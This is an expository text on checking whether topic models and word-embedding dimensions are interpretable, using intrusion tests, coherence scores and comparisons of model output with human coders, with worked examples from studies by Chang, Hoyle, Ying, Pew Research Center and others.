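In the word intrusion test, a judge sees six words in random order, such as "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", and picks the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so judges can't spot it just because it is rare. If the topic words share a theme, the intruder stands out. With a list like "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", judges can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. A topic's score is the share of judges who find the intruder.

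This scoring penalizes a topic heavily for one stray word. In a model of *New York Times* articles, the top words of one topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real intruder. The topic therefore scored below chance, although an analyst could still label it easily.

A companion test, topic intrusion, checks the link between topics and documents. The judge reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document, and the fourth is a random topic with a small share. A guess is right one time in four. Chang and colleagues scored this test with a measure they called topic log odds:

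topic log odds = average over judges of [log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic the judge picked)]

The best possible score is 0. Suppose eight judges see the invented speech about student loans with its three largest topics, higher education (0.58), health care (0.14) and regulation (0.13), and a farming topic with a share of 0.001. Six judges pick farming and score 0. The other two pick health care, because the speech mentions nurses only in passing, and each scores log(0.001/0.14), or −4.94. The average score is −1.24.

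Chang and colleagues ran both tests on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They compared LDA with its predecessor, probabilistic latent semantic indexing, and with the correlated topic model, a variant of LDA that can represent topics that tend to occur together. Each model had 50, 100 or 150 topics. They removed proper nouns, because early trials had required too much general knowledge, and paid eight online workers to judge each item.

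They also measured statistical fit in the usual way, by fitting each model to 80% of the documents and calculating the probability it gave the words in the remaining 20%. The correlated topic model usually fitted best. For example, on Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log probability per word was −7.39, compared with −7.43 for LDA (closer to zero is better). Yet the correlated topic model did worst with the judges on both tests, and LDA did best on word intrusion in most cases. Models that predicted new documents better tended to have less readable topics.

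Part of the correlated model's poor result may come from the test. If two topics are closely related, an intruder from one is hard to spot among the words of the other. The downward trend is based on only nine models per collection. That is enough to show that good fit does not guarantee readable topics, but not that it makes them less readable. The result still mattered in practice, because many researchers were using fit to choose the number of topics. Ying and colleagues later adapted the intrusion format to test sets of words and the labels that researchers write for them.

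### Scores that stand in for judges

Researchers who compare hundreds of model settings can't pay people to judge every topic each time. Most use a coherence score instead, which measures how often a topic's words occur together. The most common one uses normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b, it is

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the proportion of text windows, often ten words long, that contain both words, and p(a) and p(b) are the proportions that contain each one. NPMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they only occur together, and −1 if they never do. Suppose "students" is in 1% of windows, "loans" is in 0.4%, and both are in 0.08%. By chance, both would be in only 0.004% of windows, so they co-occur 20 times as often as expected, and NPMI is log 20 / −log 0.0008, or 0.42. A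 topic's score is usually the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words (45 pairs for ten words).

The counts come from a reference corpus, which may be the documents under study or a larger collection such as Wikipedia. The score depends on the choice of corpus, the window size and the number of top words.

Coherence scores gained acceptance after Lau, Newman and Baldwin reported in 2014 that NPMI correlated with people's judgments of topics from models such as LDA. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues asked in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) whether this also held for neural topic models, which fit topics with neural networks and often use word embeddings. They reviewed 40 papers that introduced such models and claimed more coherent topics. None of the papers had tested the claim systematically with people, and only ten clearly named their reference corpus.

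Hoyle and colleagues then fitted LDA and two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model, to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. For each model they tried 164 settings, kept the one with the highest NPMI, and sampled from its 50 topics. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each sampled topic, either by finding an intruder or by rating the top ten words on a three-point scale. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that the eight judges in Chang and colleagues' study were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

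Dirichlet-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, and LDA came second. The human results were much closer, with Dirichlet-VAE doing better on word intrusion and LDA getting better ratings. Average intrusion scores for all the models were between about 0.7 and 0.8. Across individual topics, the correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the corpora.

To test how this affects model choice, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two competing models. When NPMI showed a significant difference between the sets, people saw no real difference in 31% to 48% of cases. C_V, another popular coherence score, did better in some settings, but even at its best it was wrong about a fifth of the time.

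Some topics had high coherence but meant little to most people. One was a list of stock-market abbreviations, including "inc", "6mo", "otc" and "qtr", which often appear together in the newspaper. Its NPMI was 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3 on average. By contrast, a topic with "city", "mayor", "officials" and "governor" had an NPMI of just 0.09, yet every judge found the intruder.

In other cases the problem was the judges' unfamiliarity with the material. Only 23% found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker". These words come from the newspaper's property listings, and a housing researcher who knew the collection would probably recognise them. Crowdworkers were also familiar with the words in Dirichlet-VAE's topics only 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. When Hoyle and colleagues dropped the answers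 of people who did not know the words, Dirichlet-VAE's scores rose.

In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals, with roughly 10, 25 and 50 topics each. They then asked five philosophy students who knew the field to find the one intruder among five words, a task where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

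Coherence again predicted intrusion accuracy poorly. Top2Vec, which finds clusters of documents in an embedding space, had the highest C_V scores (0.72 to 0.80) but the lowest accuracy, at 69%. BERTopic, which also clusters document embeddings but picks topic words by how distinctive they are of each cluster, had some of the lowest C_V scores (0.52 to 0.62) and the highest accuracy, at 90%. LDA had the lowest coherence, but the students still found the odd word out more easily in its topics than in Top2Vec's.

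The margins of error for individual models were wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Some models also had easier intruders than others. Judges did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic words, but correcting for this did not change the order of the models.

A topic can be readable and still nearly duplicate another. Prouteau and colleagues therefore showed five other students sets of eight words and asked whether each set came from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec did best on this test, despite coming last on word intrusion. Agreement among the students was much lower than on word intrusion (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement).

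A modest difference in coherence is therefore very weak evidence for choosing one model over another. A few readers who know the documents are a better guide, and most social science research teams already include such people.

### Readable topics assigned to the wrong documents

Word intrusion and coherence scores depend only on β, the topics' distributions over words, and not on the topic shares that analysts put into regressions. A model with excellent word lists could assign topics to documents at random without changing either score.

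Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, deliberately built a bad topic model. They grouped word2vec vectors into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a topic. One contained "river", "creek", "lake" and "dam", and another "prohibited", "forbid" and "prohibiting". To get each document's topic shares, they averaged its word vectors and measured how similar the average was to each cluster. This gave every document nearly equal shares of all 100 topics.

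The cluster model had the best coherence of the five models they compared, on both Associated Press news and the British National Corpus, a mixed collection of British texts. It did badly when people judged topics against documents:

| | LDA, news | Cluster model, news | LDA, British texts | Cluster model, British texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (NPMI) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Judges who found the intruding topic (chance is 25%) | 84% | 39% | 66% | 48% |

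Topic log odds did not reveal the problem. The cluster model scored −0.12 on the news articles, close to the perfect score of 0, while LDA scored −0.78. When a document has almost the same share of every topic, the two logarithms in the formula are almost equal whichever topic the judge picks, so the score is close to 0. Bhatia and colleagues therefore recommend counting how many judges find the intruder instead.

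LDA made mistakes too. One news story covered a former Nevada governor's funeral, which included a Catholic mass. LDA assigned the largest share of the story to a topic whose top words were "church", "gay", "marriage", "religious" and "catholic". An analyst who labeled the topic from those words could easily miscount the story as coverage of same-sex marriage.

A perfect score on topic intrusion would still leave most of θ unchecked. Judges only have to tell three large topics from one with almost no share, so a speech that a model describes as 58% education would also pass if the right figure were 30%. Judges also tend to read only the beginning of a document. Bhatia and colleagues found that they sometimes rejected a topic that was relevant to a later passage. Some later studies have used whole documents.

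### The same test on embedding dimensions

Researchers who work on embeddings also adopted the word intrusion test. In place of topic words, they rank the whole vocabulary by its values on one dimension and take the words at the top. In the usual version, a judge sees the top four words and one intruder, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The intruder comes from the bottom half of the ranking and must also be in the top 10% on some other dimension.

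The coordinates of an ordinary embedding are arbitrary, so we would expect judges to do little better than chance. Three methods transform the vectors to try to make the odd word easier to spot.

#### Sparse coding

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, rewrote each word vector as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large stock. The method, sparse coding, looks for a set of patterns D and a list of weights a for each word vector x that make this total as small as possible:

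Σ { |x − Da|² + λ × Σₖ |aₖ| } + τ × |D|²

The outer sum runs over all words. The first term is the error in reconstructing the word's vector from the patterns. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The third stops the software from shrinking the weights just by making the patterns larger. The weights a become the word's new vector. A GloVe vector of 300 numbers became one of 3,000, 91% of them zeros.

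The second term also separates rotations that would otherwise score equally. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees leaves its length unchanged but raises the sum of its absolute values from 1 to 1.41. The total is therefore lowest for axes on which most words have a value of zero and a few have values far from zero.

Faruqui and colleagues compared four sets of word vectors with sparse versions of them, using the 25 dimensions from each on which words varied most. Three judges found the intruder in 57% of the items from the original vectors and 71% of those from the sparse ones. The top words on one original dimension were "combat", "guard", "honor", "bow" and "trim", while those on one sparse dimension were "fracture", "breathing", "wound", "tissue" and "relief".

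#### A sparse autoencoder

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts a word's 300 numbers into 1,000 units with values between 0 and 1, then approximates the original 300 numbers from those units. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus two penalties.

One penalty applies when a unit's average value over all words is above a target of 0.15. A unit with a value of 0.15 for every word would incur no penalty under this rule, but it wouldn't distinguish between words. The other penalty therefore adds z × (1 − z) for every value z. This is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest when z is 0.5, so most units end up nearly on or nearly off for a given word. Researchers have since trained much larger sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of language models.

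Three crowdworkers judged each of 300 dimensions from each set of vectors, and the majority answer counted. They found the intruder in 23% of the original GloVe dimensions and 26% of the original word2vec ones, barely above chance. One of these word2vec dimensions had the top words "leukemia", "enterprises", "wingspan", "info" and "booker". After the transformation, they found the intruder in 68% of the GloVe dimensions and 75% of the word2vec ones. One transformed dimension had the top words "wireless", "telephone", "cellular", "cable" and "broadband".

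Subramanian and colleagues also tested sparse coding, which scored only 28% on GloVe and 42% on word2vec, far below the 71% that Faruqui and colleagues had reported for it. The original vectors also scored much higher in the earlier study. One likely reason is that Faruqui and colleagues chose the dimensions with the most variation, while Subramanian and colleagues sampled theirs at random. The later team also limited sparse coding to 1,000 dimensions, although its inventors had used 3,000 for the same kinds of vector. Both choices greatly affect the score, so it is not a fixed property of the method.

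SPINE did less well in a harder setting. In *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024) applied it to French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, compared with about 15,000 in the original study. Nineteen master's students judged 200 of its dimensions, each with three top words and one intruder. They clearly identified the intruder 36% of the time and hesitated between it and one other word in a further 20% of cases. The students could also answer that all the words seemed to fit. Since they did not have to guess, the fall from around 70% to 36% probably overstates how much less readable the dimensions were.

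#### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for better axes in the existing space without adding any. Its original use was to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people speaking at once. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) applied it to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors that they had trained mostly on news and parliamentary proceedings.

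Software for independent component analysis (ICA) first rescales the data so that all directions have the same variance and no two axes are correlated. Rotating the axes then leaves the variances and correlations unchanged, so they can't help to choose between rotations. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) explain in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* that ICA therefore uses other features, such as skewness. It rotates the axes until the values along each one look as little like a bell curve as possible.

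Sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, so a direction whose values are distributed very differently is more likely to reflect a single source. An animal axis, for example, would have high values for "lions", "rabbits" and "deer" and values near zero for almost every other word. Musil and Mareček found such an axis, along with one for sounds, in a second set of vectors trained on fiction. When they multiplied each word's values on the two axes, the words with the highest products included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

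Musil and Mareček tested both ends of all 512 components, giving 1,024 items, with three judges. The judges found the intruder in 31% of items for the original vectors and 42% for ICA. This gain is more substantial than it looks because most ICA components have a clear meaning at only one end, which limits the possible score. Judges who always succeeded at that end and guessed at the other would score 60%. Musil and Mareček put the practical maximum lower, at about 50%.

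A later revision of the paper also reports results on the same test for the language model GPT-3.5, which found the intruder in 46% of the ICA items and 28% of the original ones. These rates are close to the human ones, but the model may not have succeeded on the same items as people did.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings in seven languages and found similar axes in all of them, including ones for first names, plants, and ships and the sea. This would be surprising if the axes were accidents of training. They also report an intrusion score of 1.57 for ICA and 1.13 for principal component analysis, which picks out the directions with the most variance. Software calculates this score from the embeddings, without human judges.

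Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, warn that such scores do not necessarily match human interpretations. They also consider the human test laborious, since people have to judge every dimension separately. They instead sorted more than 6,500 words into 110 categories, such as cooking and geography, and measured how strongly each dimension separates a category from other words. This takes human effort only once, but it can only find concepts already on the list.

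One of Musil and Mareček's components would not be on any such list. Its top words included "Copperfield", "Beckham" and "Letterman", the surnames of famous people called David. A judge who noticed this could name the component, but few social scientists would find it useful.

Here are the results of the three methods side by side:

| Study and vectors | Method | Dimensions tested | Judges per item | Original vectors | After transformation |
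|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four sets | Sparse coding | 25 per set | 3 | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | Sparse autoencoder | 300 | 3, majority vote | 23% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | Sparse autoencoder | 300 | 3, majority vote | 26% | 75% |
| Musil and Mareček, word2vec | ICA | 512, at both ends | 3 | 31% | 42% |

### What readable dimensions cost on other tasks

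Faruqui and colleagues found that the more readable vectors produced by sparse coding also worked better, on average, as inputs to other models. Across seven tasks, which included classifying news posts and film reviews, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2. The main exception was a test of word similarity, in which the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.44 to 0.42 for word2vec's skip-gram vectors. The new vectors were also 10 to 20 times as long as the originals.

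SPINE's results were more mixed. It improved performance on all six classification tasks that Subramanian and colleagues tried with GloVe vectors, but on only three with word2vec vectors. Performance on word similarity got worse with both, and the correlation for word2vec fell from 0.68 to 0.63. More dimensions made the units easier to read, but performance on other tasks dropped severely at 2,000 or more. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot found similar losses on word similarity with the British National Corpus, on which SPINE took about 36 hours of processor time and word2vec took half an hour.

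The losses on word similarity matter more to social scientists than the gains on classification, because many of them report cosines and nearest neighbours. They could avoid the problem by using the sparse vectors to interpret dimensions and the original vectors to measure similarity.

Musil and Mareček expect no loss from ICA, because it is a linear transformation. This holds for an ordinary regression, which makes the same predictions from the ICA components as from the original coordinates if the analyst keeps all the components. But cosines generally change, because the rescaling step stretches some directions more than others. ICA also can't produce more components than the embedding has dimensions, so it has less room to separate concepts than the sparse methods.

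### Why topic scores and dimension scores are not comparable

Judges found the intruder 70% to 80% of the time for the topics in Hoyle and colleagues' study, and 23% of the time for raw GloVe dimensions. The two tests differ too much to use the ratio of these scores, about three to one, as a measure of relative readability.

The different chance rates are easy to correct for and make little difference. A score of 75% is 70% of the way from chance to a perfect score with six words, and 69% with five.

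The choice of intruder is a bigger problem. For a topic, the intruder is a prominent word from another topic. For a dimension, it has to be in the top 10% on at least one other dimension, which excludes almost no words. If the dimensions of a 300-dimensional embedding were independent, a word's chance of missing the top 10% on all 299 others would be 0.9²⁹⁹, or less than one in a trillion. In practice, then, the intruder is more or less a random word from the bottom half of the ranking. Musil and Mareček instead took the intruder from the top 10% of another component, without requiring a low value on the one they were testing. As the philosophy of science study found, how close the intruder is to the other words affects how often people spot it.

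Judges and scoring also vary. A majority vote usually gives a higher figure than an average of individual answers. If three judges each find the intruder 60% of the time independently, a majority will find it about 65% of the time. A fair comparison would show the same people topics and dimensions from the same documents, with intruders matched on frequency and on similarity to the other words. None of these studies did that. Comparisons within a study are safer because the original and transformed vectors went through the same test, and all three teams found that the transformed vectors did better.

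None of the three embedding studies had people check documents either. An analyst who wants to use a readable dimension as a variable still has to combine the values of individual words into a score for each speech, usually by averaging them. The cluster model of Bhatia and colleagues went wrong at this step.

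## How researchers check and report topic labels

Suppose a topic model shows that women in a legislature spend more of their speaking time on a topic than men do. The finding means something quite different if the topic is "healthcare" than if it is "reproductive rights", and the topic's words may fit both labels. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) give this example in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, and they encountered this ambiguity in their own model of Facebook posts by US senators. One topic's ten most probable words included "health", "care", "affordable", "coverage" and "medicaid", and none was about reproduction. After reading 50 posts typical of the topic, they labelled it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". Research assistants who saw only lists of its probable and distinctive words called it "Planned Parenthood", after the organisation that runs reproductive health clinics.

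### How people arrive at a label

In spring 2024, Hingmire, Li and colleagues asked 36 people to label topics and explain their reasoning (*Objectifying the Subjective*, 2025). Each person saw the 25 most probable words for each of five topics, but none of the documents. Fourteen people in the United States labelled topics from Senate speeches given between 2015 and 2017. One topic's word list began with "health", "zika", "women", "planned", "parenthood" and "virus". Their labels for it included "Healthcare", "Abortion and birth control", "Health Emergencies" and "African Aid". The person who wrote "African Aid" associated Zika, Ebola and abortion with Africa, although the Zika epidemic of those years was mainly in the Americas.

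Hingmire and colleagues think that people start from a few words that stand out and fit the rest around them. For example, one topic began with "freedom" and "religious" and had "cuba", "war" and "cuban" further down. One person started from the first two words, wrote "Religious Freedom in American Government" and doubted that the Cuban words belonged. Another started from "cuban" and "war", wrote "Spanish-American War" and was puzzled by the words about religion. Recent news also influenced people. One participant linked a foreign policy topic to the current war between Russia and Ukraine, despite knowing when the senators had given the speeches.

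The participants also rated ten statements about each topic, including one about how easy it was to label. Their agreement on these ratings was poor or moderate for eight of the fifteen topics. It was good for the Zika topic, so people can give a topic similar ratings and still disagree about what it is.

Most of the people who labelled the Senate topics were crowdworkers, and a specialist in Congress would probably label them better. Gillings and Hardie concluded in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis* (2023) that labels depend considerably on the analyst's specialist knowledge. A knowledgeable team benefits from this, but readers without the same knowledge cannot judge the team's labels from the word lists.

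### What published articles show their readers

Political scientists who introduced topic models to their field designed checks for each study. For instance, in a 2010 analysis of Senate press releases, Grimmer showed that senators wrote more about the issues handled by committees they chaired. Anyone who knows Congress would expect this, so it is some evidence that the topics matched their labels.

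Ying and colleagues checked whether this habit had lasted by looking up every article in three leading political science journals from January 2018 to January 2021 that contained the phrase "topic model". Of the 20 they found, 13 used topics as the outcome to explain and 8 used them as a predictor. Nineteen gave word lists for at least some topics, four reported statistics such as model fit or coherence, and five reported a tailored check of what the topics meant. More than half gave only word lists.

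Even the tailored checks varied in thoroughness. In one article, researchers tested two of 450 topics against theoretical expectations, and in another, they compared one of 46 topics with outside events. In the most thorough check, from a study of village assemblies in India, researchers tested the topics against theoretical predictions and against survey answers from people who had observed the meetings.

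These counts cover only checks that readers can see. Ying and colleagues consider reading the documents essential, but they did not count authors' statements that they had done so, because readers cannot verify them. Some teams had probably done much more checking than they reported.

Readers can learn little about what a topic measures from its word list alone. One article's topic on the European debt crisis included word stems such as "eurozone", "bank" and "greec", which fit the label well. It also included "auster" and "deficit", which seem to fit two of the article's other topics better, "Austerity Trade-Offs" and "Macro/Fiscal". To know whether the topic measures the crisis or arguments about government spending, a reader would have to see the documents.

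Most topic models are also used only in the article where researchers first fit and check them, so no later user will discover their faults. By contrast, political scientists extensively tested NOMINATE, a method for estimating legislators' ideology from their votes, before it became the basis of thousands of studies.

Readable output can make this problem worse. The essay *Words Alone* warns that humanists may overestimate how coherent topics are, and that their usual way of working keeps them from noticing. Ying and colleagues deliberately made a bad model by stopping the software after one round of fitting. Its topics still looked reasonable at first glance because the software had started from a good initial guess.

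### Testing topics and labels with crowdworkers

Ying and colleagues wanted checks that were cheap to run and easy to report. They fitted five structural topic models to 163,642 posts by US senators. One was the unfinished model, with 10 topics. Three were ordinary models with 10, 50 and 100 topics, and the last had 500 topics, which is almost certainly too many for such short texts.

Workers often found the original word intrusion test too hard, so a revised version shows them four sets of four words. Three sets come from one topic and the fourth from another, and the worker picks the set that does not belong. In one example, a set from the main topic was "voting", "nominee", "court" and "confirmation", and the intruding set was "serve", "veterans", "overseas" and "fight". Seeing twelve words from the main topic makes its theme easier to recognize.

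For the 100-topic model, they found the intruding set nearly 85% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The unfinished model did worst, and the 500-topic model did worse than the 100-topic one. Each model's score was almost the same when its 500 tasks were repeated.

Ying and colleagues also argue that the test is supported by its ranking of the models, which was consistent with their statistical fit. This is weak support, since Chang and colleagues found that models with better fit could have less readable topics. The low score of the deliberately unfinished model is better evidence that the test works.

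A coherent topic can still have the wrong label, so Ying and colleagues designed two further tests for the labels themselves. They chose ten domestic topics and ten military or international ones from the 100-topic model. The researchers labelled them after studying the word lists and 50 posts per topic, while research assistants wrote a second set of labels from the word lists alone. Some of the differences were large:

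| Label written after reading posts | Label written from word lists |
|---|---|
| Equal Pay for Women | Working Class |
| Student Loan/Debt | Economy |
| International Trade | Manufacturing |
| Military Sexual Assault | Military Affairs |

In the label intrusion test, a worker reads a post and sees four labels. Three belong to the domestic topics with the largest shares of the post, and the worker has to find the one that does not. In the optimal label test, the worker picks the label that best summarises the post from four options, only one of which belongs to the post's main topic. All the posts were about domestic policy, so wrong options from military or international topics were easier to spot.

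| Test | Source of the wrong options | Correct, labels from reading | Correct, labels from word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion | Domestic topic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Label intrusion | Military or international topic | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Optimal label | Three domestic topics | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Optimal label | Three military or international topics | 96.4% | 91.8% |

Reading the posts made the most difference when workers had to tell similar topics apart. When the intruder came from military or international affairs, the hasty labels did as well as the careful ones. A high score therefore means little unless the wrong options are as close to the right one as the research question requires. Labels from word lists might be good enough for a study that compares domestic with foreign policy. But if a study compares healthcare with drug abuse, even the careful labels would be a concern,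 since workers still missed a domestic intruder about three times in ten.

The remaining topics in the model might do worse, because the team had picked topics that all its members considered coherent and had labelled most consistently. Facebook posts are also short and written for the public, so workers could understand them easily.

Ying and colleagues do not propose a pass mark, because a score also depends on how difficult the documents are. They point out that their tests, like topic intrusion, cannot show whether topic shares are accurate enough for a regression. A batch of 500 tasks cost between $20 and $60, and each evaluation took less than three days.

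### Comparing a model's decisions with those of human coders

In the label tests, people choose among four options. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, gave its models a harder task in a 2018 study of what gives meaning to Americans' lives. Respondents answered in their own words, and the researchers wanted to count how many mentioned themes such as health, money or family. A topic model would be useful for this only if it picked out the same answers for each theme as a person would.

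Pew Research Center's *Interpreting and validating topic models* (2019) describes how researchers checked topics from CorEx, a topic model that lets the analyst suggest keywords for each topic. Two CorEx models gave them 92 topics that seemed interesting and interpretable. They then wrote a short description of each topic and compared it with samples of answers.

Reading the answers changed the researchers' view of several topics. One consisted of little more than "health", "healthy" and phrases containing them. They feared it would miss people who used other words, but nearly everyone who raised the subject used one of these. Most meant that they were well, so the researchers narrowed the label to "being in good health". Another topic, about politics and the state of the world, failed because people wrote about "the world" when they discussed politics, but also when they wanted to travel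 it or make it a better place. The topic matched many irrelevant answers with the word included and missed many relevant ones without it.

The researchers dropped 61 of the 92 topics at this stage. For each of the remaining 31, two of them independently read 100 randomly chosen answers and marked those that matched the description. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

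κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of answers on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each marked the same number of answers as before but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each mark 10 out of 100 answers, and 8 of the answers they mark are the same. They disagree on only four answers, so pₒ is 0.96. By chance, both would mark an answer 1% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 81% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.14 / 0.18, or 0.78. If only 2 of the 10 marked answers were the same, the coders would still agree on 84% of all answers, because both leave most answers unmarked. But kappa would fall to 0.11, showing that they hardly agree on what the topic is.

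The researchers required agreement of at least 0.7, measured by kappa. Seven of the 31 descriptions scored below that, although they had seemed clear as written. If two people who know the project cannot agree on which answers fit a description, nobody can tell whether a model has measured it correctly.

Rare topics were hard to check because 100 random answers might contain only a few examples. Pew Research Center's *How keyword oversampling can help with text analysis* (2021) describes how the researchers drew new samples for these topics, in which half the answers contained a related keyword, and then used weights to correct for the uneven sampling. This gave them enough examples to confirm agreement on seven topics that they might otherwise have abandoned. In the end, they had 24 topics that people could identify reliably.

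Finally, Pew Research Center researchers compared the models' decisions with their own. *Are topic models reliable or useful?* reports that the models failed to reach a kappa of 0.7 on six of the 24 remaining topics, so only 18 of the original 92 passed every check.

The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which assigned an answer to a topic if the answer contained any of the keywords they had suggested to the models. This failed on only one topic. For 14 topics the two methods gave identical results, because the models had used the keywords unchanged. On nine of the other ten, the models did worse, with an average kappa of 0.79 compared with 0.91 for the keywords. The models had added words that had other meanings in some answers, and sometimes left out obvious ones such as "kids" and "children".

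Pew Research Center concluded that topic models are good for exploring a collection of documents but poor at classifying them, and that only checking by hand can show whether a topic measures what researchers claim. Pew used keyword lists for its final analysis, which let it increase the number of themes from 23 to 30.

The comparison somewhat favoured the keywords, since the researchers had refined both the keyword lists and the topic descriptions on the same survey answers. The answers were also short, and Pew acknowledges that topic models might do better with longer documents or larger collections. Neither point accounts for the six failures, which occurred even though the researchers had prepared the topics more carefully than most are prepared. The models' output was readable enough for the researchers to find the faults, but they had to read thousands of answers to do so.

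### What a full set of checks would include

Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023), in *ValiTex*, bring such checks together in a framework for text measures of all kinds, from word lists to language models. They ask researchers for three types of evidence:

- Substantive evidence is the reasoning behind the measure. A researcher who wants to measure attention to higher education would define it, explain how it should show up in speeches, and justify her choice of texts, model and unit of analysis.
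- Structural evidence comes from inspecting the model and its output. For a topic model, this includes looking at the topic words and reading the documents with the highest shares of each topic.
- External evidence comes from comparing the measure with independent information, such as a set of speeches that people have coded by hand.

A checklist marks each step as recommended or optional for a given method, and researchers should explain why they skip any recommended step. Birkenmaier and colleagues insist on all three types of evidence because each can mislead when used alone. For example, a biased model's results may still correlate with the right outside events, so a good external result does not prove that the measure is sound.

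For topic models, Birkenmaier and colleagues recommend coherence scores and make word intrusion tests optional. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Hoyle and colleagues that coherence scores often differ between models when people see no difference. Birkenmaier and colleagues do say that no such score is enough to establish validity. They also recommend comparing results with human coding for every method, and this is a much stronger check.

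The substantive step is also awkward for topic models, because researchers often use them when they do not know the categories in advance. One workaround, used by Schwitter and colleagues, is to define the topics on one part of the documents and have people apply the definitions to the rest.

Hingmire and colleagues suggest publishing a "topic card" for each topic, which would record who interpreted the topic, their background, why they chose the label, and how much the results depend on that label. In the example at the start of this section, a reader could see that someone had considered the label "reproductive rights" and what the finding would mean under it.

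### Whether practice has improved

In *Beyond Standardization*, published in June 2025, Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues reviewed 789 studies from January 2004 to March 2022 that used topic models and mentioned validation. They counted 138 ways of validating a topic model, even after merging methods that differed only in name or detail. The average study used four, and no combination of methods became more standard over time.

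Between 2011 and 2022, the share of studies that judged topic quality by inspecting the model's output rose from under 40% to almost 70%. The share that compared topics with outside knowledge, such as real events, rose from 10% to nearly 25%, while the share that measured errors against a reference, often human coding, fell from 60% to about a third. Readable topics make inspection easy, and 77% of studies with a substantive research question relied on it. Only 23% of those studies measured errors, the kind of comparison that exposed Pew's six failures.

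The review left out studies that never mention validation, so it cannot show how many researchers skip it. It also does not cover work published after March 2022. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues doubt that one standard could suit every use of topic models, so they ask researchers to explain why their checks fit their question. They also warn against using the same result both to validate a label and as a finding. For example, a researcher who accepts the label "reproductive rights" because women talk about the topic more cannot then present that difference as a finding.

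More recent evidence concerns a different method, in which researchers ask a large language model to label texts or produce scores. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, across 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks and only one type of evidence for another 28, usually a comparison with human coding or another measure of the same concept.

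Many of these comparisons were weak. Researchers often reported simple percentage agreement, which can be high for a rare category even when kappa is close to zero. One reference sample contained only 50 of 68,000 posts, so it would include about one example of a category that applied to 2% of posts. For 29 of the tasks, the researchers defined the concept with no more than a word or short phrase.

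Still, 22 of the 27 papers compared their measure with another measure of the same concept, while only five of the 20 topic model articles in Ying and colleagues' review reported any tailored check of meaning. The journals and counting rules differ, so this does not prove that practice has improved. Part of the difference may come from the methods. A researcher who prompts a language model starts with a named concept, so asking people to code the same texts for that concept is an obvious check. With a topic model, the researcher chooses the name after seeing the words, and by then already has a plausible word list to print. More than half of the articles that Ying and colleagues reviewed did no more than print such a list.

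## Comparing embedding neighbours and meaning axes with human judgments

An embedding's coordinates come with no word lists, so analysts seldom try to interpret them. Most look at a word's nearest neighbours, or draw a line through the space from one idea to its opposite and see where words fall along it. Researchers have compared the results of both methods with human judgments.

### Reading neighbours and drawing axes

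A word's nearest neighbours can show how its use has changed. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) describes earlier research showing that "gay" moved during the twentieth century from near "cheerful" and "frolicsome" to near "lesbian" and "bisexual". A reader can understand this result without knowing what any coordinate stands for.

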